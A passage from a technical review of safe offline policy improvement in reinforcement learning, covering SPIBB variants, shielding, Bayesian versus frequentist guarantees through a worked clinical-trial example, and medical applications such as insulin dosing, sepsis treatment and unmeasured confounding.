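Another way to reduce the data needed is to use observations from one state to estimate transitions in others. In a factored model, several variables describe the state, and the next value of each depends on only a few of them. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 states. If each variable depends on three, there are only 10 × 8 = 80 probabilities to estimate per action, and many states provide data for each one. Simão and Spaan developed versions of SPIBB for such models, and Wienhöft and colleagues credit this work with reducing the data needed.

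*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* deals with cases where the same unknown probability appears in many places. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. The user labels the transitions with symbols such as p and 1 − p, without knowing their values. Parametric SPIBB then pools the counts of all state-action pairs that have the same labels. If 80 pairs share their labels and the record has 5 observations of each, each pair has a pooled count of 400.

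The paper argues that pooling leaves SPIBB's safety proof intact because it only merges identical experiments, but this claim looks too strong. SPIBB's proof also requires enough examples of what happened after a well-observed action, including any rare actions that followed. Suppose an action always leads to a state where the baseline's only option succeeds 30% of the time, and the recorded data contain one visit to that state, which ended in success. SPIBB has only one observation of the first action, so it keeps that action's baseline probability. Parametric SPIBB pools the action with all other actions whose outcome is certain, so it counts as well observed. In the estimated model, success then has probability 1, so the new policy may take the action every time.

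In the experiments, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. But the worst runs fell below the baseline in three of the five problems, and by more with pooling than without it. The paper's explanation is that a wrong shared estimate affects many states at once. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses in rock-paper-scissors and kept the savings in data. All the losses were within the allowed ζ, but this bound was very loose, at about 2,895 in a taxi-driving problem.

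The same paper removes some actions before using any data. For each state, it computes the highest value achievable if every transition had its worst possible outcome. For each action, it computes the highest value achievable if every transition had its best possible outcome. If an action's best case is below the state's worst case, no optimal policy takes that action. This test requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Removing these actions reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude in two problems and had no effect in the other three. A more exact test, which uses a general solver for systems of equations and inequalities, took six hours to check one action on the small grid.

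### When the record shows only part of the state

When the recorded state is not enough to predict what comes next, a policy can treat a finite memory, such as the last few observations and actions, as the state. SPIBB can then count how often each action follows each memory. The catalogue firm's 13 variables, which summarised a customer's history, served the same purpose.

A longer memory leaves less data per state on average. With 10 possible observations and 3 actions, remembering only the present observation gives 10 states. Adding one earlier observation-action pair gives 300, and adding two such pairs gives 9,000. A shorter memory keeps the counts high but may omit something that matters, such as a drug that a patient received last week. The estimated model can then be wrong even with unlimited data, and the theorem no longer applies. Choosing the memory therefore adds an assumption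 that neither δ nor the count threshold covers.

### Blocking unsafe actions

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* keeps SPIBB from copying a dangerous baseline by adding a shield, which the method computes from the same data. The user has to specify which states are unsafe, which states the system should reach, and which transitions are possible. The method then works as follows:

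1. Put an interval around every estimated transition probability, so that all the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each action, compute the worst-case probability, over the intervals, of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one, if the safest available actions follow.
3. Block the action unless this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.
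4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, divide their probability equally among the remaining actions, and run SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

If a baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the second, the shielded baseline takes the other two with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35. SPIBB's guarantee then applies to improvement over this shielded baseline, which may perform worse than the original.

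The safety guarantee applies to each action separately and does not account for risks already taken. With θ = 0.2, the shield can allow an action that has a 10% chance of disaster if a safe route exists afterwards. A policy that takes such an action ten times has a 65% chance of disaster. The intervals are also wide when data are scarce. With 64 states, 4 actions per state and three possible next states per action, 100 observations of a state-action pair give an interval of about ±0.22 at δ = 0.1. When no action in a state meets the limit, the method allows those that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies.

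The shield still helped considerably in the experiments, especially with small datasets. In the largest problem, a maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the average over the worst 1% of runs with the shield was better than the average over all runs without it, at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, policies from the shielded methods almost never had a negative value, which would have indicated a risk of falling in. But in three of the four problems, the baseline chose half its actions at random, so it took many dangerous actions that a shield could remove. A hospital's current policy would probably leave less room for this kind of gain.

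### Large and continuous state spaces

The helicopter experiments used distances between states to compute pseudo-counts. Another source of pseudo-counts is a density model, which estimates how probable each state and action is in the data. Suppose it gives a pair the probability p, and p′ after training on that pair once more. If these probabilities came from real counts, p would be N/n and p′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the size of the dataset. Solving for N gives

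N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If p = 0.1 and p′ = 0.1089, the pair has a pseudo-count of about 10. A much larger increase after one more observation would mean that the pair was rare.

Researchers developed pseudo-counts mainly for exploration, where a system looks for unfamiliar actions to try. Simão and colleagues consider them not robust enough for safe policy improvement. Missing one unfamiliar action does little harm in exploration, but in safe improvement the new policy may choose an untried action because its pseudo-count and estimated value are both too high. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that their neural-network version of baseline bootstrapping has no theoretical guarantee, although it did well in the helicopter task.

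### Pessimism and staying close to the data

Most offline reinforcement learning handles uncertainty in other ways. Pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, and behaviour-regularized methods penalise policies for moving away from the recorded actions.

Pessimism can guarantee improvement over the behaviour policy, up to some slack. Suppose a method computes a lower bound L(π) that holds for all policies at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the bound for the baseline is too low by at most w. If the method picks the policy with the highest bound, then

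ρ(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) ≥ L(π_b) ≥ ρ(π_b) − w

The new policy can therefore fall short of the baseline by at most w. For w to be small, the data only need to cover what the baseline does, and a large enough dataset generated by the baseline usually will. Gaps elsewhere lower the bounds of other policies but don't make the choice unsafe. SPIBB has an advantage when the baseline itself sometimes takes rare actions, because their full uncertainty counts towards w, whereas in SPIBB the errors shared by the new policy and the baseline largely cancel.

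Finding a valid L(π) that is not far too low is the hard part. DUIPI, one method Scholl and colleagues tested, subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value. In the waterfall problem with a million recorded steps, its policies averaged 38.0 in the worst 1% of runs, and its lower bound was 37.6. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB reached at most 35.4. With 50,000 steps or fewer, DUIPI only removed the baseline's random actions. Its bound assumes normally distributed action values and ignores correlations between them. DUIPI also sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the data, until Scholl and colleagues added a rule against this.

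Deep methods train a neural network, the critic, to predict action values. Some train the critic to give low values to actions that are rare or absent in the recorded data, but the argument above works only if the resulting policy values are lower bounds. Proving that they are requires assumptions about what the network can represent and how well the training worked, and the recorded data cannot confirm those assumptions.

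TD3+BC, a widely used behaviour-regularized method, maximizes the critic's prediction minus a penalty for the squared distance from the recorded actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that, for a fixed critic, this penalty amounts to keeping the policy close to the *average* recorded action in each state. That average can be much worse than the behaviour policy. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to drive straight into it.

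Choi and colleagues study a version that improves the policy in several small steps, each staying close to the previous policy. They prove that the total improvement is at least a nonnegative term for the distance moved, minus the optimization errors and twice the largest error in the estimated objective. They don't show that these errors are small in a trained network. For the bound to apply to a policy's true value, the error in the estimated objective must also include the difference between the recorded states and those the new policy would visit. The result therefore doesn't guarantee improvement over the behaviour policy.

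Choi and colleagues' experiments also show how much scores depend on the strength of the penalty. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert, TD3+BC averaged 66.6 with strong penalties, 41.9 with moderate ones and 19.3 with weak ones. With four small steps, the corresponding averages were 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4. They got these scores by running every policy in the simulator, which is impossible with batch data alone.

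## Bayesian and frequentist guarantees compared

The Bayesian and frequentist versions of the safety condition can lead to opposite decisions with the same data and the same δ, even in a problem as simple as choosing between two treatments.

Suppose a clinic knows that its current treatment, the baseline, succeeds half the time. An alternative succeeded in 14 of 20 recorded trials. The clinic wants 95% confidence that the alternative is better before adopting it, so δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.

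### Fourteen successes in twenty trials

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.7 − √(ln 20 / 40) = 0.43 on the alternative's success rate. This is below 0.5, so the clinic keeps the baseline.

The inequality holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1. When every outcome is a success or a failure, we can calculate the probability exactly. An alternative that was only as good as the baseline would have 14 or more successes in 20 trials with probability 0.058. This is just above 0.05, so the alternative also fails the exact binomial test.

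A Bayesian analyst might start with a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This prior is Beta(1, 1), and the beta distribution is the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet. Adding the 14 successes and 6 failures gives the posterior Beta(15, 7). The probability that the alternative is better than the baseline is then 0.961, so the analyst adopts the alternative.

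A more sceptical analyst, who expects most alternatives to be about as good as the baseline, might start with Beta(10, 10), which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The posterior probability that the alternative is better is then about 0.90, so this analyst keeps the baseline.

The rules also differ in how they would behave over many sets of 20 trials:

| Rule | 95% lower bound after 14 of 20 | Successes needed | Chance of adopting an equally good alternative | Chance of adopting one that succeeds 70% of the time |
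|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.43 | 16 | 0.6% | 24% |
| Exact binomial test | 0.49 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% |
| Uniform prior | 0.51 | 14 | 5.8% | 61% |
| Beta(10, 10) prior | 0.47 | 16 | 0.6% | 24% |

The uniform-prior rule adopts an equally good alternative in 5.8% of datasets. This is harmless, but the rule also adopts slightly worse alternatives more than 5% of the time if their success rate is above about 0.492. It therefore breaks the frequentist guarantee at δ = 0.05, but only for alternatives that are worse by less than one percentage point. However, it finds a real improvement much more often than the exact test does.

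### What each side guarantees, and to whom

Behzadian and colleagues write the two guarantees in a form that makes them easy to compare. Let F(D) be the policy that a method computes from dataset D, and G(D) the lower bound it reports for that policy. The frequentist guarantee is

Pr( ρ(F(D), M\*) ≥ G(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ, with D random and M\* fixed,

and it has to hold whatever M\* is. The Bayesian guarantee is

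Pr( ρ(F(D), M) ≥ G(D) | D ) ≥ 1 − δ, with M random and D fixed.

The frequentist guarantee suits someone responsible for many uses of a method, such as a regulator or a company that supplies software to hospitals. If 1,000 clinics each ran 20 trials of an alternative that was no better than the baseline, about 21 would adopt it under the exact test and 58 under the uniform-prior rule. The regulator can rely on the figure of 21 without assuming which success rates are plausible. But a clinic with 14 successes in 20 trials wants to know how likely its own alternative is to be better than the baseline, and the exact test does not give that probability.

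The Bayesian guarantee answers the clinic's question if the clinic accepts the prior. If 21,000 alternatives have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, each possible number of successes, from 0 to 20, occurs in about 1,000 of them. The uniform-prior rule adopts the 7,000 alternatives with at least 14 successes. About 57 of these are worse than the baseline, including 39 of the 1,000 with exactly 14 successes, so the guarantee holds in this population by a comfortable margin.

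Both guarantees imply a weaker one, that the method fails with probability at most δ when the true model is drawn from the prior and the data are drawn from that model. The frequentist guarantee limits the failure rate for each model and the Bayesian guarantee limits it for each dataset, so averaging either one gives this result. In the imagined population, the uniform-prior rule has an average failure rate of 57 in 21,000, or 0.3%. But the rate can be much higher for particular models, as it is here for the alternatives just below 0.5.

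### Dependence on the prior

Real treatments probably don't have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose that 90% of proposed alternatives are exactly as good as the baseline and the other 10% succeed 70% of the time. An alternative with 14 successes in 20 trials then has only a 0.37 probability of being one of the better ones. Depending on the prior, the same record can give a probability of 0.96, 0.90 or 0.37. An optimistic prior can even justify a change without any data. Under Beta(14, 6), for example, the alternative starts with a 0.968 probability of being better than the baseline.

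The exact test's error rate doesn't depend on what kinds of alternatives people propose, but the share of adopted treatments that are better does. Out of 1,000 alternatives from the same population, the test would adopt about 19 of the 900 that are no better and 42 of the 100 that are better, so about 31% of the adopted treatments would be no better. A frequentist analyst can run the test without a prior but needs one to estimate how many of the adopted treatments are better.

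Priors matter more in sequential problems because they have far more unknown probabilities. In the catalogue problem with 500 customer groups, for example, a flat prior still had 98% of the weight after ten observations of an action.

### Choosing among many policies

Suppose the clinic has tried ten alternatives, 20 times each, and all are exactly as good as the baseline. The chance that at least one has 14 or more successes is 45%. To keep the overall error rate below 5%, a frequentist analyst can test each alternative at δ/10, which raises the requirement to 17 successes. The analyst with uniform priors still adopts an alternative with 14 successes and gives it a 0.961 probability of being better, however many others the clinic tried.

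This follows from the prior, even if it seems reckless. With ten independent uniform priors, the probability that at least one alternative beats the baseline is 99.9% before any trials, so anyone who accepts those priors should expect a search to find an improvement. Someone who doubts that should use a hierarchical prior, in which the ten success rates come from a common distribution that is itself unknown. Nine mediocre results then lower the estimate for the tenth. A Bayesian analysis has to rely on the prior for protection against lucky results, whereas a frequentist correction protects against them even if none of the ten alternatives beats the baseline.

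The frequentist correction makes the bounds much looser when there are very many policies. RSVF and the value-at-risk operator avoid much of this loosening because, once the data are fixed, their bounds need to hold only for the value function they return.

### Repeated looks at the data

A clinic might check the results after 10 trials and again after 20, and adopt the alternative if it passes either time. With a uniform prior, the alternative would need at least 8 successes in the first 10 trials or 14 in all 20. An equally good alternative passes at least one check in 8.9% of cases, compared with 5.8% for a single check after 20 trials. If the clinic kept checking forever, it would eventually adopt such an alternative with probability 1. The same would happen with the exact test if the clinic used δ = 0.05 at every check.

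The Bayesian guarantee still holds under repeated checks because the posterior depends on the results and not on when the clinic planned to stop. If the prior is right, at least 95% of the alternatives the clinic adopts are better than the baseline, however it schedules its checks. But this percentage is again an average over the prior, and the error rate can be much higher for alternatives with success rates close to 0.5.

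A frequentist analyst can allow for continuous checking with a betting bound like the one Karampatziakis and colleagues use for gated deployment. A gambler who starts with $1 and spreads the bets evenly over success rates between 0.5 and 1 has about $2.48 after 14 successes in 20 trials, short of the $20 needed at δ = 0.05. With 16 successes, the gambler has about $20.54. In this example, checking after every trial requires one more success than the exact test does.

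Recorded data can have a similar problem even if nobody checked them repeatedly. If doctors stopped using a drug after two early failures, the number of observations depended on the results. Inequalities that assume a fixed number of observations then need a correction, but the posterior does not, as long as the doctors based their decisions only on what the record shows.

### Small samples and large ones

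The exact test requires at least five trials before an alternative can be adopted, because four successes in four trials have probability 1/16 under an equally good alternative, which is above 0.05. The uniform-prior rule allows adoption after four successes in four. The exact test also can't use its full 5% error allowance in small samples. With 20 trials, the closest available error rates are 5.8% and 2.1%, so the test has to use the lower one.

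The two calculations differ by only one success. The exact test's 0.058 is also the probability that the success rate is below 0.5 under a Beta(14, 7) distribution, while the uniform prior leads to Beta(15, 7). This difference matters in 20 trials but hardly at all in 2,000. With 1,037 successes in 2,000 trials, the exact test gives 0.051, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.951 that the alternative is better, and even the sceptical prior gives 0.950.

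Lobo and colleagues use the general result behind this agreement, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under mild conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the usual estimate, with the same spread as that estimate has over repeated datasets. The 5th percentile of the posterior and a 95% lower confidence bound are then almost equal.

In a decision problem, Bayesian and frequentist bounds converge only if observations of every action in every state keep accumulating and the prior becomes negligible. Batch data often don't cover every action. If the baseline never takes some action, the posterior for that action is still the prior after a million records. A frequentist bound must then allow for the action's worst possible result, while a Bayesian bound depends on what the analyst assumed, and more data from the same baseline won't bring the two closer.

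Hoeffding's bound doesn't converge with the others either. For success rates near 0.5, its margin in large samples is about 1.5 times that of the exact test, so it needs about 2.2 times as much data for the same margin. With 2,000 trials, it requires 1,055 successes, while the exact test requires 1,038.

### Which kind of guarantee SPIBB gives

Laroche and colleagues' proof for SPIBB uses the model estimated from observed frequencies and a concentration inequality, which limits how far those frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities. The proof has no prior or posterior, although they state their safety condition in terms of a posterior over models. They also write that SPIBB gives Bayesian bounds, while importance sampling gives frequentist ones.

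The inequality has the same form as the one behind what Petrik and Russell call the Hoeffding confidence region. They state that the probability is over datasets, with the true model fixed. SPIBB's theorem therefore gives a frequentist guarantee, and calling it "Bayesian" is a mistake. In their conclusion, Laroche and colleagues call the guarantee "PAC-style", which is a better description.

A user of SPIBB doesn't have to defend a prior, but also can't conclude from the record that the new policy is good with 95% probability. Frequentist and Bayesian conclusions can differ widely. Suppose an alternative succeeded in all 20 trials, which gives a Hoeffding lower bound of 0.73 on its success rate. An analyst with very strong earlier evidence that the rate is close to 0.5, such as a Beta(1000, 1000) prior, would still expect a rate of about 0.505 and would be almost certain that the bound is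 false. This doesn't contradict the frequentist guarantee, because an alternative with a success rate of 0.5 would succeed in all 20 trials in only about one in a million datasets.

SPIBB's experiments also measure two different failure rates. In the gridworld, the researchers generated 100,000 datasets from the same environment, so the results show how often the method fails in one fixed model. The tests on random models used a new model for every run, so they show the failure rate averaged over a population of models. A method could look safe on that average while failing often in one unusual kind of model.

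With the low count thresholds used in practice, SPIBB provides neither guarantee. Suppose it chooses between the clinic's two treatments, and both have more observations than a threshold of 10. SPIBB then gives all the probability to the treatment with the higher estimate, so 11 successes in 20 trials are enough for it to adopt the alternative. The threshold makes large mistakes rare but does little to prevent small ones. SPIBB would adopt an equally good alternative in 41% of datasets, one with a success rate of 0.4 in 13%, and one with a success rate of 0.3 in 2%.

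### How much of the allowed risk the methods use

A method that is allowed to fail 5% of the time but never does probably gives up some improvement. Petrik and Russell measured this in a test where a single action leads to one of five states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They drew the true probabilities from a uniform Dirichlet prior, generated 200 datasets of each size, and computed 95% lower bounds on the expected value of the next state.

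The bounds from Hoeffding regions and from credible regions never exceeded the true value in 200 datasets, so their true failure rates are probably below about 1.5%. RSVF's bounds were too high in about 5% of datasets, the maximum allowed. Using the average model gave the closest estimates but no meaningful protection.

By a rough calculation, with 100 observations and five equally likely next states, a Hoeffding region for this action has a radius of about 0.36. The worst case moves half of that, a probability of 0.18, from the state worth 5 to the state worth 1, which puts the bound about 0.72 below the estimate. The 5th percentile of the posterior, which RSVF uses here, is about 0.23 below the estimate. The Hoeffding region would need about ten times as much data to give an equally small margin.

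The test favoured the Bayesian methods because the true model was drawn from the prior they used. But Petrik and Russell also helped the Hoeffding method by treating transitions absent from the data as impossible, which makes the regions smaller but could leave out a rare disaster. They also tried a smaller region that is valid only if the analyst knows how the states rank by value, and used it even where the ranking was not known. With 50 states and 5 actions, this region would be a little over half as wide as the usual one. The Hoeffding bounds never failed, even with these shortcuts.

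RSVF never failed in two full decision problems. One was river swimming, with a uniform prior, and the other was a model of a growing pest population, with a prior based on how such populations grow. In river swimming, credible regions were only slightly better than Hoeffding regions because the prior added little information. Credible regions did better in the pest problem, and RSVF did better still.

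In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, an earlier short version of this work, Russel and Petrik (2018) found that RSVF's bounds were almost twice as tight as those from credible regions in a similar pest problem. They attribute RSVF's remaining conservatism partly to the union bound and to taking the worst case separately in each state, which can also affect frequentist robust methods. So in sequential problems, much of the excess conservatism comes from how a method combines uncertainty across states, whether its guarantee is Bayesian or frequentist.

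### The guaranteed value under each kind of guarantee

Behzadian and colleagues computed Bayesian and frequentist guaranteed values on the same five problems. The table gives the gap between the guaranteed value and the best value in the average model, as a fraction of that best value, at δ = 0.05. A gap of 0.12 means the method guarantees 88% of the best value. When the best value is positive, a gap above 1 means the guaranteed value is negative.

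| Problem | Bayesian, standard sets | Bayesian, reshaped sets | Frequentist, standard sets | Frequentist, reshaped sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Pest control | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With standard sets, the Bayesian guarantee is often only slightly better than the frequentist one. The large differences appear after reshaping the sets, which reduced the gap by a factor of 2.8 on average in the Bayesian setting but only 1.6 in the frequentist setting. For balancing a pole, reshaping hardly helped in the frequentist setting.

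One likely reason is that a Bayesian analyst can use posterior draws to measure how large the reshaped set needs to be. The frequentist version needs a new inequality that holds for every possible model, and Behzadian and colleagues derive theirs by adding up Hoeffding bounds. The frequentist version also requires the shape to be independent of the data that determine the size, so strictly the analyst should use separate data to choose each. Behzadian and colleagues acknowledge that frequentist bounds of this kind are generally useful only with quite large samples.

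The smaller Bayesian gaps are an advantage only if the prior is reasonable. The table shows how much each method guarantees but not how often the guarantee fails.

### Scoring policies by a posterior percentile

A guaranteed value can be far too low even when the policy itself is good. Lobo and colleagues' scores avoid this problem because they measure the posterior percentile that each policy reaches, and not the bound. In the inventory problem, the scores at three values of δ were:

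| Method | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk operator | 458 | 475 | 483 |
| Credible regions | 370 | 378 | 391 |
| Hoeffding regions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-robust method | 461 | 478 | 485 |

The Hoeffding policy probably scored 0 because it orders no stock, and so spends and earns nothing. Credible regions scored about a fifth lower than the value-at-risk operator at δ = 0.05. Even with more risk allowed, at δ = 0.3, they scored well below the operator at δ = 0.05. The loss therefore comes mainly from the shape of the regions, which is consistent with reshaped regions scoring 454.

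The soft-robust method gives weight to the average value and has no percentile guarantee. In river swimming, it scored 62 against the value-at-risk operator's 69 at δ = 0.05, but 165 against 100 at δ = 0.3. So at δ = 0.3 there was a policy with a percentile of at least 165 that the operator did not find. Lobo and colleagues suggest that aiming for a high average helps when less protection is needed.

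These scores favour Bayesian methods because each score is a percentile of the posterior. Hoeffding regions also protect against models that have almost no posterior probability, but that protection does not improve their scores. A frequentist test would fix a true model, generate many datasets from it, and count how often each method returned a policy worse than the baseline. Even in such a test, ordering no stock would be a poor policy for a shop with a profitable baseline.

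The experiment also shows little about the operator's formal guarantee. With 30 states and δ = 0.05, that guarantee requires the 0.17th percentile in each state. The inventory policies came from only 80 posterior draws at a time, far too few to estimate such an extreme percentile without assuming a particular distribution.

A loose bound doesn't always lead to a worse policy. In river swimming, the policies from credible regions and from the version of the operator that assumes a normal posterior both scored exactly 67.27, so they are probably the same policy. The looser bound would matter only if it made the policy fail a safety test.

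### Four sources of forgone improvement

Methods for safe policy improvement lose potential gains in four ways, and each family loses them differently:

| Source of loss | Lower bounds with a held-out test | Percentile methods | Baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose inequalities | Large with exact bounds, small with the bootstrap | Union bounds and a separate worst case in each state | Enormous in the theorem, avoided in practice with low thresholds |
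| Held-out data | Always | None with a Bayesian guarantee | None |
| Restricted policies | Only when the search mixes in the baseline | Usually deterministic policies only | The main loss in practice |
| Outright refusal | The main loss with little data | When the guaranteed value is below the baseline's | No safety test, but no change if all actions are rare |

Loose inequalities increase the amount of data needed. To have an 80% chance of adopting a treatment that succeeds 70% of the time, the clinic needs about 37 trials with the exact test and 65 with Hoeffding's inequality. The difference is much larger in sequential problems. For example, SPIBB's count condition required 8.2 million observations of every action in a 25-state problem.

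High Confidence Policy Improvement uses a fifth of the data to search for a policy and holds out the rest to test it. This makes the test's margin only about 12% wider than if the test used all the data, but it leaves the search with much less data. Suppose the clinic has 100 trials of each of two alternatives, with true success rates of 0.7 and 0.6. A search that uses all the trials picks the better alternative about 93% of the time, while one that uses only 20 trials of each picks it about 75% of the time.

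**Restricted policies.** If an alternative succeeded in all nine of its trials, every rule in the first table would adopt it, including Hoeffding's. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would not, although it would switch after 11 successes in 20 trials. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that SPIBB is not optimal even for their own criterion, because it searches only policies whose improvement it can evaluate safely. Percentile methods can choose any action in any state, but they usually consider only deterministic policies, so they can miss a random mixture that would guarantee an improvement.

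When a method rejects a better policy, the whole improvement is lost. If the alternative treatment succeeds 70% of the time, a clinic with 20 trials can expect an average success rate of 62% under the uniform-prior rule, 58% under the exact test and 55% under Hoeffding's inequality. Choosing the treatment with the better record would give 69%, but with no protection if the alternative were worse. Similar rejections occurred with the exact truncated bound in mountain car and with the robust method's safety test in Laroche and colleagues' benchmark.

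Refusal does less harm when the organisation can collect more data. Petrik and Russell point out that a low guaranteed value is useful because it can lead an organisation to collect more data or keep its baseline for now. If the clinic ran 40 trials instead of 20, it would adopt the better treatment 81% of the time under the exact test, instead of 42%.

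## Use in medicine

In most hospitals, the baseline policy is the judgement of many clinicians. Hospitals do not record its action probabilities, so analysts have to estimate them from patient records, which adds a source of error.

Doctors in intensive care may change a patient's drugs every few hours but learn whether the patient survives only days or weeks later. When the only reward comes at the end, per-decision importance weights don't help. Clinicians also act on information that is never recorded. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, point out that insurance claims contain diagnostic codes but no notes on how ill a patient was. Electronic medical records contain more, but probably never everything that influenced a decision.

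### Insulin dosing in a simulator

Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian approach on a medical problem without these difficulties. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, which harms them over time, and too much can cause confusion, coma or death. The experiment used this rule for the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

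CF and CR are settings that differ between patients. A physician proposes a range for each, and the algorithm looks for a better, narrower range using the patient's own data.

The patient was an adult in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The patient ate three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times. Each day, the experiment drew CR at random between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. Each of the 27 candidate policies drew the settings from a quarter of this area, so its importance weight was 4 on days when the settings fell inside its area and 0 on other days. About a quarter of the days counted towards each candidate, however many meals the patient ate.

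The reward penalised blood sugar above or below the target, with double weight on low values. The constraint covered only low values and required that, with probability at least 0.95, the new policy not make low blood sugar more prevalent. The algorithm used t-tests to compare each candidate with the current policy, allotting δ/28 to each of the 28 bounds. It then chose the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that passed. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on t-tests.

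In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A similar algorithm without the constraint often did so when it had little data, even though its reward also penalised low blood sugar. Its failure rate fell to roughly 5% with about 75 days of data. The constrained algorithm began to propose changes frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay. It proposed its first changes after about a month, and after about five months it proposed one in every trial.

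There were no failures in 200 trials, so the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. But the experiment used settings drawn at random with known probabilities, with one choice per day and the result measured the same day. Hospital records have none of these advantages. Thomas and colleagues say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Researchers in this field discuss sepsis more than any other medical problem. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes it as a dysregulated response to infection that damages the organs, and a leading cause of death in hospitals. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and must repeatedly decide how much of each to give.

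In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They trained it on intensive-care records and evaluated it with importance weights and the statistical bootstrap. They reported that a 95% lower bound on the value of its policy was above a 95% upper bound on the value of the clinicians' own decisions. If both bounds were valid, the policy would pass a safety test.

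Gottesman and colleagues objected that few recorded patients had received the treatment that such a policy would have given them, so the evaluation depends on a small part of the data. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the importance weight of patient i. If all n weights are equal, the effective sample size is n. Suppose that one of ten patients has a weight of 7, three have a weight of 1 and six have a weight of 0. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 52, so the effective sample size is 100/52, or about 1.9. The weighted average is then roughly as precise as an ordinary average over two patients.

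Long treatments make the effective sample size very small. Suppose a new policy always recommends one particular dose, each patient's treatment has 20 decisions, and clinicians choose the recommended dose 70% of the time at each decision. Only 0.7²⁰ of the patients, or 0.08%, receive the recommended dose throughout. In a record of 10,000 patients, that is about eight people, and everyone else has a weight of zero. If 80% of patients survive under the new policy, an average over eight patients has a standard error of 14 percentage points. To get a 95% lower bound only two points below the estimate, a hospital would need about 1,080 matching patients, which would take a record of about 1.4 million patients.

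A bootstrap interval can hide this. If the true survival rate is 80%, there is a 17% chance that all eight matching patients survive. The weighted estimate is then 100% in almost every resample, so the lower bound is also 100%. A bound with a nominal 5% failure probability would therefore fail at least 17% of the time.

### What recent reviews report

A recent review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, concludes that treatment policies like the AI Clinician's need careful validation, attention to causal factors and prospective tests on patients before hospitals use them. Another, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), lists reinforcement learning as one of several approaches to fluid treatment, alongside methods that only predict how much fluid a patient will need or how the patient will respond to it.

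The OVISS study derived a rule for when to start the vasopressor vasopressin and evaluated it on existing patient records, so it doesn't show what happens when doctors follow the rule. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) describes OVISS, apparently by mistake, as a prospective trial of treatment advice from reinforcement learning.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes a prospective study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The same review reports that hospitals had widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before an independent study found that it detected only 33% of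 sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

### Unmeasured confounding

A confounder is something that affects both which treatment a patient gets and how the patient fares. Analysts can adjust for a confounder that is in the record, but one that is missing can lead them to the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

Suppose a drug has no effect, and a group of patients look identical in the record. Half are mildly ill, and 90% of them survive, while the other half are severely ill, and 50% of them survive. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, and they give the drug to 20% of the mildly ill and 80% of the severely ill. Then 58% of the treated patients survive, compared with 82% of the untreated, so the drug seems to lower survival by 24 percentage points.

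With a million patients, a 95% bound on this difference would be only about 0.15 points from the estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong by 24 points. The failure probability δ covers the chance that the recorded patients are an unlucky sample. Here the sample correctly shows what happened to the patients whom doctors chose to treat, and the error comes from assuming that other patients would have fared the same way. Lower bounds from importance weights, Bayesian posteriors and baseline bootstrapping all rely on this assumption, so none of their guarantees covers the error.

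Hormone therapy after menopause is a well-known real case. Kallus and Zhou describe an observational study in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, which suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the programme's randomised trial, the women who got hormones had so much more heart disease that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. Prescriptions then fell by 80%. A common explanation is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better, and the data did not record these habits.

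### Improving on existing care despite confounding

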